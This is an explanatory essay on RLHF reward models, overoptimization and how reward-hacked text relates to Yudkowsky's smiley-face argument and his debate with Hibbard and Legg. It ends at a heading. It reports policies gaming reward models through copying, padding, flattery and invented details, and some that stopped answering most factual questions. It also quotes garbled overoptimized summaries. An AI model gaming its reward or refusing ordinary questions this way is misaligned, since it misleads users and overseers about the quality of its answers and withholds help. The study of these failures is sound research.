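# What text that exploits language model reward models looks like, and whether it bears out the smiley-face argument

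## How reward models are trained and how text comes to exploit them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number meant to track how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and human judgment is too slow and expensive to apply to everything a model writes during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a language model at OpenAI produce two million responses during training, with at most 60,000 human judgments available. They trained the reward model on those judgments, then used it to score responses in place of people. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is usually called the policy.

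A reward model can be wrong, and a policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce text that exploits its errors. An exploit is a feature of text that raises the score without making the response better. Exploits are a nuisance for chatbot users, but they are also some of the only direct evidence of what happens when a machine optimizes hard for a learned standard of value. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI doing this with a learned classifier of human happiness would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces.

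### From comparisons to scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to a set of prompts. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on those answers produced the reference model, which is the policy before any training on scores. Its text is still close to human writing. The contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written responses to each prompt from best to worst, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The ranking dataset included about 33,000 prompts.

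Labelers rank texts rather than give them marks out of ten because people compare texts more consistently than they score them. When Ziegler and colleagues tried marks, two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and their marks drifted as the policy's writing changed.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

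P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The difference in scores is the log odds that a person picks A.

The reward model starts out as a language model. Ouyang and colleagues replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a surprising choice changes the model's weights much more than an expected one.

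The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score wouldn't change its result, so a score has no meaning as an absolute grade (Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by hand, at the average score of the human-written answers). The comparisons also cover a narrow range of text, since most of the responses came from models that had only learned to imitate the contractors. The reward model still scores text unlike anything in that set, called off-distribution text, but no human choice has corrected those scores.

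Even on familiar text, reward models often fail to predict which response a person will prefer. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose judgments they had trained on with 72% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 70%. The labelers agreed with one another about as often, roughly 73% of the time.

### Training the policy against the score

During training, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. A cruder method, best-of-n sampling, draws n responses from the unmodified policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This also favors high-scoring text, but it can only return text that the unmodified policy would write.

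Almost everyone who trains a policy this way adds a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If π(y) is the probability that the policy writes response y, and π₀(y) the probability that the reference model writes it, the policy trains on

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

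where β sets the price. Suppose the policy has become 100 times more likely than the reference model to write some response. The logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so at β = 0.1 the response loses 0.46 points. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence itself.

Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Ziegler and colleagues had given three reasons for it: it keeps the policy's output varied, keeps the text in the range where the scores are meaningful, and keeps the text coherent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still draws the penalty as part of the basic RLHF loop.

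What would the policy become if training worked perfectly? Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, answer the question with and without the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text and writes nothing else. This would happen even if the reward model were flawless, because the objective gives no credit for variety. With the penalty, the best policy is

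π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Insert this distribution into the objective, and the objective turns into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two are identical, so nothing can do better. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating: the reference model is the prior, and the score is the evidence.

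The formula helps predict whether exploiting text will be readable. Suppose a reward model scores a string of gibberish 5 points above a good answer, and the reference model is 10⁴⁰ times less likely to write the gibberish than the good answer. Twenty tokens in a row, each a hundred times less likely than the natural choice, are enough to produce that ratio. At β = 0.1, the score advantage multiplies the odds of gibberish by exp(50), roughly 5 × 10²¹, and the gibberish remains extremely rare. At β = 0.05, the factor is exp(100), and the best policy writes the gibberish about 2,700 times as often as the good answer. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the two become equally likely when β equals the gap in scores divided by the gap in the reference model's log probabilities.

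They also point out that β is small in practice. At a commonly used setting of 0.001, a score advantage of just 0.1 makes one of two otherwise equally likely responses more than 10⁴³ times likelier than the other. The exact figure isn't reliable, because score scales differ between projects, but it suggests that the penalty alone can't keep most RLHF text readable. Part of the explanation must be that real training stops well short of the best policy, since it can only reinforce responses that the policy happens to sample. The optimum, meaning the highest-scoring response that a given search can reach, therefore depends on the search as well as on the reward model.

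Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages of fiction without the penalty for departing from the reference model, using a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward. One continuation included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and a second continuation of the same passage was nearly identical. In the same project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place. The policy then wrote fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the opening, which was the kind of text the instructions told labelers to rate lowest. The policy moves toward whatever text the reward favors, and that text stays fluent only if the policy stays close to the reference model.

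### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is training past the point where a rising reward-model score still means better responses. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized policy does score higher, even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of how good a response is.

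*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first study to measure this carefully. Its models are old now, but later work still starts from its design. Tracking real quality throughout training would have taken an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model instead of humans to define which responses were good. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those, keeping the rest for testing. Then they optimized a policy against a proxy, using either PPO without a KL penalty or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

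The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Two simple curves fit the gold score, with constants a and b that differ between the two methods:

- best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

In both curves, a is the initial rate of improvement and b determines how strongly improvement slows as d grows. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve based on samples of up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

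As proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the drag term b shrank smoothly, and for reinforcement learning a single value of a fit every size. A larger reward model therefore moved the peak further out and made it higher without changing the shape of the curve. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Surprisingly, a larger policy did not overoptimize sooner, and the gold scores of a 1.2-billion and a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, because it halted the policy at some point along the same curve without raising the curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

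Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to off-distribution text. A feature that went along with quality in the comparisons (their example is length) stops doing so once the policy has pushed it far enough, but the proxy keeps rewarding it. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall under ordinary assumptions. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent, well-behaved noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise, but average quality still rises, only more slowly than the proxy score.

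Later work has largely found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and measured how much extra comparisons help. The best achievable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only about 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000, the range they tested. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, not a trained policy. If the law also holds for trained policies, collecting more of the same data will not be enough to eliminate overoptimization.

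A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes an eventual decline in quality as consistent across training methods and model sizes. But when Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small policies with an ordinary KL penalty, the gold score mostly leveled off instead of falling, even though between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The penalty can explain the difference, since a strong enough one keeps quality from falling much even while the policy exploits the proxy. Gao and colleagues used no penalty, and when Wang and colleagues loosened theirs, the gold score declined measurably.

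Gao and colleagues print responses for only one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of ten responses was "A sponge", which is correct. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes. It raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge, so the gold model also makes mistakes. All three responses are readable English, but best-of-n could hardly have produced anything else, and the paper has no samples from the reinforcement-learning runs, where a policy can move much further from its starting point. The curves show where the score and quality diverge, but one has to read the text beyond that point to find out whether it is padded prose, flattery or noise.

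### Two sources of exploits

In the gold-and-proxy design, every exploit is a mistake by the proxy, because the gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work. With real people, there is also a gap between the choices labelers make and what anyone wanted from them. An exploit can arise because the reward model mispredicts what people prefer, or because it correctly predicts a preference that is itself a weakness.

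Reward models can misjudge text in simple ways. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Wang and colleagues built two reward models on different base models, Qwen and Llama, using comparisons from the same pool and matching the two for accuracy at just under 80%. They then asked policies trained against each reward model about studies, laws and companies that do not exist. Policies trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against the Llama one did so in only 17% to 30%, but they had also stopped answering most ordinary factual questions, leaving 67% to 98% of them unanswered and typically explaining how to look the answer up. Because the comparisons came from the same pool, much of the difference must come from the reward models.

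The summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' project illustrate a weakness in the preferences themselves. Their policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, which was not what the researchers had hoped for. Yet labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The reward model had learned the labelers' preferences correctly. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and checking whether a sentence appears in the source is a fast way to check that it is true. The summaries still had some value, since 29 of the 30 news summaries that the researchers checked were accurate, compared with 6 from the untrained model.

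In principle, showing the high-scoring text to new people from the same group, with the same instructions, would tell these sources apart. If they reject it, the reward model was wrong about their preferences. If they choose it, the reward model was right, and only a judge with more time, more knowledge or better instructions will see the fault. More comparisons and a larger reward model reduce the first kind of error, but with the second they would only make the reward model better at predicting a labeler's shortcut.

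Some exploits will mix both. People may mildly prefer some feature within the range of text they have compared, and the reward model may extend that preference to amounts of the feature that nobody would choose. The new judges would then approve of text from early in training and reject text from later, so the test result can depend on when someone samples the text.

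## The smiley-face argument and what it predicts about text

The smiley-face argument began as a criticism of a proposal in Bill Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard expected people to build machines far more intelligent than themselves, and he wanted those machines to care about human welfare. He rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are always ambiguous and a superintelligent machine would be good at finding loopholes. He suggested giving machines emotions instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness would reinforce the behavior that led to it.

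RLHF follows much the same plan, with the reward model as the recognizer and the policy as the machine that learns from it. But unlike Hibbard's recognizer, which would observe people, a reward model receives only a prompt and a response, with no information about what the answer did for the user.

### From mannequins to smiley faces

Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, first objected to the plan on a mailing list in May 2003. He wrote, as quoted in Hibbard's reply (2003), that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the recognizer, as would a drug that made everyone euphoric. The plan would seem to work until the AI became able to replace people with mannequins.

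Hibbard answered that intelligence consists of using a model of the world to predict the long-term effects of behavior, so an intelligent machine would come to connect happiness with family life, food, freedom and friends. He argued that babies start out valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and that these simple values grow into a rich set of values about their mothers. He said that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

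The smiley-face example comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a book chapter that Yudkowsky circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether a network trained on smiling faces would also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as one, and whether the galaxy would then "end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces" if the AI had the power to do it. A machine that could build things molecule by molecule would get far more reward by making these pictures than by making people happy.

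Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called these assumptions contradictory because they make the AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one, a distinction even simple neural networks can learn. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* objects to a related scenario, in which an AI rewires everyone's brain so that people are happy sitting in bottles of dopamine. It argues that most people would consider a human who suggested this insane, so it seems odd to call a machine that suggested it superintelligent. Both objections take "intelligence" to include good sense about goals as well as skill in reaching them, while Yudkowsky's scenario requires only the skill.

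### Telling apart and classifying

The dispute depends on a distinction that Yudkowsky (2006) drew in an email to Hibbard on June 12. He granted that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile. Any computer program could do the same by checking whether the pixels in the two images are equal, which requires no information beyond the images.

Classifying is a different task. It requires deciding which images belong together as smiles, and the pixels alone don't settle that. The right answer can also depend on the purpose. Yudkowsky made the argument well known in *Magical Categories* (2008), where he pointed out that someone sorting artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint, but someone deciding what a superintelligence should produce more of would not want to count her.

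The essay uses a counting argument to address whether enough labeled examples could convey the purpose. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. The argument is easier to check with a four-pixel image, which can take 16 forms. If a teacher labels ten of them, there are still 2⁶, or 64, ways to sort all 16 that agree with every label. Each of the six unlabeled images counts as a smile in 32 of those ways and as a non-smile in the other 32. The labels alone therefore don't determine how the learner sorts the remaining images. That depends on its inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others.

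In Yudkowsky's example, an AI trains on three smiles as positive cases and on frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. It later encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. One classification groups the molecular smiley faces with the smiles and another excludes them, but both fit the training data perfectly. The AI's learning method determines which one it adopts, so it may not adopt the correct one, which depends on what people want.

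The count shows that examples can't guarantee the wanted classification, but not that a real learner will pick a bad one. A commenter under the essay objected that the argument, followed through, would mean that neural networks and induction in general can never work, when they often do. That seems right as far as it goes, so Yudkowsky's case depends on the further claim that success on familiar examples doesn't guarantee success on new cases from a different source, such as a molecular smiley face.

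He illustrated this with a story that has circulated in AI for decades. The US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photos of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the rest. It classified every test photo correctly. Then the Pentagon ran its own tests, and the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather.

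The tank story probably never happened, and Yudkowsky warned that it might not be fact. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 that contradict one another. In some, the network picks up the angle of the shadows or the darkness of the film, and in others it has to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The story probably began with a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. In an email that *machine learning and unintended consequences* reproduces, Fredkin recalls remarking, after a talk about a network that detected tanks, that one picture came from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one. So the story seems to have grown out of a suspicion, and it isn't evidence that trained networks fail in this way. Better evidence includes the reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies.

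The story also lacks a search for inputs that the network would misjudge, which the smiley-face scenario needs. A recognizer that errs on a tiny share of possible inputs may do little harm when the inputs arrive by chance. The same errors matter much more under a powerful search for high scores, because the search concentrates on inputs that the recognizer overrates.

Yudkowsky also told Hibbard that more computing power would not help, since "a neural network the size of a planet" would have failed in the same way if trained on the same examples. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, size did help, perhaps partly because a larger language model brings more knowledge to the same comparisons. Yudkowsky's claim was therefore too strong, but it had some basis, since the gold score still peaked at every size.

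### The exchange with Shane Legg

In the comments under *Magical Categories*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave a better version of Hibbard's objection. He agreed that maximizing happy faces was a bad goal, but he thought that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions. A superintelligent machine might fill the world with happy faces if that were its goal, but it would not do so because it had confused smiling faces with happy people.

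Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would know that a face with half its skin burned off was an unusual case, but this knowledge would not tell it whether to count the face as smiling. Legg admitted that he wasn't sure whether it should count. There is also no single correct abstraction to find. An apple can be grouped with red things, products of evolution or economic resources. Yudkowsky added that Legg's point worked against Hibbard's proposal, because a machine whose reward depends on smiles will keep pursuing them even if it knows that smiles are not happiness.

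This last reply seems the strongest. Hibbard's 2001 design has two parts, a recognizer that simple machines learn early and a much more intelligent machine that acts on its output. Legg may well be right about what the intelligent machine understands, but if the recognizer is hard-wired, that understanding doesn't affect the reward. RLHF has the same division. A policy may represent the difference between a useful paragraph and padding quite well and still learn to pad, because the reward model's score determines which responses training reinforces.

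Legg replied with a proposal for joining the two parts. The tank network had learned from scratch on a small, biased set of photos. He argued that a machine with vast amounts of information from many sources would form good models of happiness, wisdom and kindness, and that people could then "open up its 'brain'" and make those models its goals. Later critics of Yudkowsky similarly appeal to language models' grasp of human concepts.

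Yudkowsky answered by comparing values to poisons. Grouping substances by their own properties will not put all the poisons together, because whether a substance is poisonous depends on how it interacts with the complicated human body. Experiments can at least find the boundary for poisons. He thought human values had a similarly complicated boundary, and that a machine trained to predict people's responses would not find it. Such a machine would learn what makes people say yes, and to predict well it would have to include their yes to cocaine and to arguments whose flaws they haven't noticed. The prediction task does not require it to separate approval that people would stand by from approval that they would not.

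Reward models learn exactly this kind of prediction. Their training takes no account of why a labeler chose a response.

The essay also imagines an AI whose recognizer makes no mistakes about smiles. The AI would behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, it would tear off a human face, wire it to smile constantly, and make endless copies. The molecular smiley face comes from a recognizer error, since people would not call it a smile. Everyone would call the wired face a smile, so the mistake there was choosing smiles as the goal. The two sources of exploits in text, reward-model errors and weaknesses in people's own preferences, differ in the same way.

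### Did Yudkowsky misdescribe the proposal?

In an email of June 5, 2006, Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using neural networks like those in the tank story, that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation of his idea, and that he had since replaced the idea with a better one.

Hibbard was right that his proposal did not depend on neural networks. His 2001 article mentions them once, when it notes that many researchers were working on neural networks and other learning machines. In a later email, he explained that he meant reinforcement learning as a way of stating the problem, which any number of algorithms might solve. But this matters little, because the counting argument applies to every method that generalizes from labeled examples. Yudkowsky made a similar point on June 6, when he wrote that Hibbard had not presented any algorithm that avoided the problem. This also answers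 most of the complaint about poor implementation. If nobody knows how to build a recognizer that classifies unfamiliar cases as people would wish, then assuming a good implementation means assuming that the problem has already been solved.

The complaint about the outdated idea is stronger. In 2004 Hibbard had proposed two learning processes that would both keep running. One would learn to recognize humans and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from humans. The other would learn behavior, reinforced by happiness as the first process currently recognized it. He argued that people agree on classifications well enough to understand one another, and that a machine could learn this consensus if it were rewarded for classifying things as humans do. People very clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He also accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion to speak of classifying as humans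 do rather than recognizing as accurately as humans do.

Yudkowsky saw no important difference between the two designs, because "agreement" is one more category that the machine has to learn. It might count tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. That reply is fair, but it overlooks an advantage of the revised design, which is that people could object to the first few smiley faces, whereas a hard-wired recognizer's first mistake is permanent. For language models, the equivalent is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Yudkowsky argued that correction would come too late for a superintelligence, because an enormous number of smiley faces would outweigh people's frowns. But this depends on the AI's power over the world, and a policy that only writes responses for labelers to compare has no such power. The argument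 therefore applies most directly to training against a fixed reward model.

Hibbard could also have complained that Yudkowsky's quotation in the chapter stops just before the sentence that adds health and wealth to the machine's values. It also omits the next paragraph, where Hibbard warns against reducing those values to a single number. Maximizing average happiness, he wrote, might reinforce behavior that caused the deaths of unhappy people. So he had seen that maximization could go badly wrong. Adding health and wealth doesn't remove the problem, because a machine would have to learn to measure them too. It might make the machine's values harder to exploit, since a smiley face is neither healthy nor wealthy. A reward model in ordinary RLHF returns a single number, as Hibbard warned against.

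Yudkowsky said he singled out Hibbard because the book's editors wanted him to name people who held the views he criticized, and because Hibbard had published his in "a peer-reviewed AI journal". The article in fact appeared in *Computer Graphics* and describes itself as a column. The published chapter kept the 2001 quotation and added a footnote about the 2004 design and Hibbard's objections. By then Hibbard had repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he still doubted that it would inevitably fail. Yudkowsky's criticism was fair to the passage he quoted but less fair to Hibbard's views as a whole.

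### Worthless, unrecognizable and prompt-independent

Applied to language models, the argument is about the response that the reward model scores highest. It requires this response to be worthless, but not to be unrecognizable to people or the same for every prompt.

Anyone can recognize a smiley face, yet a galaxy full of them would be worthless. The same is true of the mannequins and the wired faces. *Squiggle Maximizer*, a related thought experiment, describes an AI that values something "people would consider almost worthless", such as molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. This definition is also about worth, and it leaves open whether a person could tell what the object resembles.

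Repetition has a separate cause. An AI that collects reward for every smile will find whatever counts as a smile and takes the fewest resources to make, then fill the galaxy with copies. A reward model scores one response at a time, so text has no direct equivalent of filling space with copies. A policy would give the same answer to every prompt only if some text scored near the top regardless of the prompt. This is possible because labelers compare responses to the same prompt, and most of those responses at least try to answer it, so few comparisons would teach the reward model to score irrelevant responses lower.

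Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Any of these made-up responses could exploit a reward model:

| Response | Recognizable? | Worthless? | Prompt-independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound method, padded to twelve paragraphs | Yes | No | No |
| A confident, well-written method that doesn't work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Praise for the question and an offer to help, with no method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
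| Scrambled word fragments that score well only after this question | No | Yes | No |
| Scrambled word fragments that score well after any question | No | Yes | Yes |

The padded answer is the mildest case. The padding exploits the reward model by raising the score without helping the user, but the user still gets the stain out. Finding many answers like this would show that reward models have errors that training can exploit, which is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's conclusion.

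The clearest evidence for the claim that the optimum is worthless would be that people who know what the user needed, and have time to check, find nothing useful in the highest-scoring responses. A steady fall in quality as the search gets stronger would also support it, especially a fall below the level of the reference model. A strong search with no penalty that still ends in good answers would count against the claim. Quality that levels off well above the starting point would too, but only if the search had kept finding higher scores and no penalty had constrained the policy.

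A good answer found by a weak search is weak evidence about a reward model's optimum, since a stronger search might have found something worse with a higher score. A worthless text that outscores every good answer anyone has tried is much stronger evidence, even if no training run would ever produce it. It doesn't prove that the optimum is worthless, because an untested good answer might score higher still, but it does show that the reward model can't be relied on to rank good answers first.

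The choice of judges also matters, because if people like a response that flatters them, their ordinary ratings won't show that it is worthless. That case resembles the wired face more than the molecular smiley. It would support Yudkowsky's wider warning about learned standards of value, but it wouldn't show that the reward model had misclassified anything.

Recognizability is easier to measure. Readers can say whether a response is language and what it is about, and the reference model's probability for the text gives a rough numerical check. Text that nobody can read and that the reference model would almost never write supports the claim that the optimum is unrecognizable. Fluent text counts against that claim only if the search could have moved away from fluent text. Best-of-n sampling and a KL penalty both favor natural text, so readable output from either is weak evidence about what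 the reward model scores highest. Readable text from an unrestricted search would refute the claim about recognizability but would not affect the smiley-face argument.

One way to test prompt-independence is to attach a high-scoring response to unrelated prompts and see whether its score stays high. If it does, and if training on varied prompts leads to nearly the same text each time, the claim holds. An exploit that works only with its original prompt counts against the claim. Many cases will fall in between. For example, a phrase may recur in answers on every subject while the rest of each answer stays on topic, in which case only the phrase is prompt-independent.

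It is also important to vary the prompt. Korbak and colleagues showed that maximizing a score without a KL penalty leads to a single response, even when the reward model is flawless. A policy that always gives the same answer to the same question may look like a small version of the tiled galaxy, but that sameness is not evidence of a flaw in the standard of value.

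## Two early training runs: pleading summaries and wedding parties

Some of the best-known overoptimized text comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models at OpenAI to write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries of Reddit posts. They deliberately overoptimized one policy to see how much optimization the reward model could withstand. The paper's supplement prints eight of that policy's summaries, all of them angry, misspelled pleas. Researchers at OpenAI overoptimized another policy by accident, and it turned every story it continued into a wedding party.

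### The summarization project

Stiennon and colleagues followed up on the work of Ziegler and colleagues, whose policy had learned to copy sentences because labelers liked copying. They wanted their own labelers to judge summaries as the researchers would, so they trained them on practice comparisons, answered questions in a shared chat room, and fired the weakest performers. Before seeing the post and comparing two summaries of it, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which helped expose ambiguous wording. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

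The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. "Purpose" meant that the summary should serve the same purpose as the post, and a companion guide for rating summaries gave the example of asking for advice.

OpenAI trained the reference model for the summarization run on human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and had collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries by the end. It used much the same training method for InstructGPT two years later.

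The feedback training worked well. Labelers preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate people, the figure was 43%. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries, which later models also do. After a correction for length, labelers still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. That policy also copied slightly less from the posts than its reference model did. It could summarize news articles too, although its feedback training had used only Reddit posts. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the project, reports that labelers rated its news summaries above the human-written ones after a correction for length. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt the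 procedure with public models and again found gains that grew with model size.

With a stronger KL penalty, the same method produced summaries that people preferred to human-written ones, so careless labeling or a useless reward model can't explain the strange samples.

### Past the peak

To see where the improvement would stop, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL penalties and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's predictions became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. This result is based on human judgments, unlike the later curves of Gao and colleagues.

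The printed samples come from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 from the reference model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two policies behind the paper's main results. For a 48-token summary, a divergence of 18 means the policy is on average about 1.5 times as likely as the reference model to write each token it chooses. At 250, it is about 180 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling would need around 10¹⁰⁹ summaries per post to reach the same divergence, so in practice only a trained policy could reach it.

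The reward model's training data contained nothing like this. The model was an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of those included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy had a divergence of just 1.8 from its starting model. The most heavily selected summaries in the set were the best of 63, which corresponds to a divergence of 3.2.

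Stiennon and colleagues then collected about 17,600 more comparisons, more than two-thirds of which involved policies trained against the earlier reward model, and trained a new reward model on the old and new comparisons together. This is roughly the approach in Hibbard's revised proposal. It is unclear whether the new model would have failed in the same way, because the only policies they list as trained against it are the two that stopped at 14 and 18.

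Overoptimization also happens without a learned reward. Stiennon and colleagues also selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality peaked sooner than with any of their reward models, and at a much lower level.

### The pleading summaries

The supplement prints each sample beside a human-written summary of the same post. In one, a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics. In another, a tenant's fridge broke a month ago, the landlord hasn't repaired it despite numerous discussions, and the tenant wants a cold beer and asks what to do. The overoptimized policy's versions of these two posts run in parallel:

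| Part of the summary | Gymnastics | Fridge |
|---|---|---|
| Who is at fault, and for what | "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" | "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" |
| Why it is unreasonable | "despite obvious interest???" | "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" |
| What suffers | "negatively effecting long term fitness progress" | "negatively effecting lease" |
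| In which respects | "both personally and academically thoght wise?" | "both financially and relationally thoght wise?" |
| The plea | "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls" | "want change this dumbass shitty ass landlord behavior now please pls halp" |

The other six follow the same template. All eight samples contain "despite", a triple question mark, "negatively effecting", some version of "thoghtwise", "dumbass" and "pls". In six, somebody does something "stubbornly", and in four of those the verb is "postponees". Five end in "pls halp". The person at fault, the offense and the part of life it damages change with the post.

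Stiennon and colleagues describe the samples as long, low quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but add that they "do still reflect the rough gist of the post". That is fair for the fridge summary, which conveys that the landlord won't fix the fridge and that talking hasn't helped, but generous for some of the others. One human-written summary is about a girlfriend who hides her activity on social networks, while the policy's version has her "obsessively snooping through personal stuff". In another, the writer's replacement at work spends all day watching Netflix, while in the policy's version an employee keeps putting off a replacement. The policy's template includes someone behaving badly, so its summary about a man who only wanted to learn gymnastics describes him as a procrastinator with a terrible policy.

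Still, most of the samples contain enough detail to match them to their posts. The pseudonymous researcher janus, who discussed them in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), was impressed by how well the template could compress almost any post from an advice forum. In many of those posts, people do complain about someone's stubborn behavior, describe the harm it causes and ask for help.

### Where the pleading may come from

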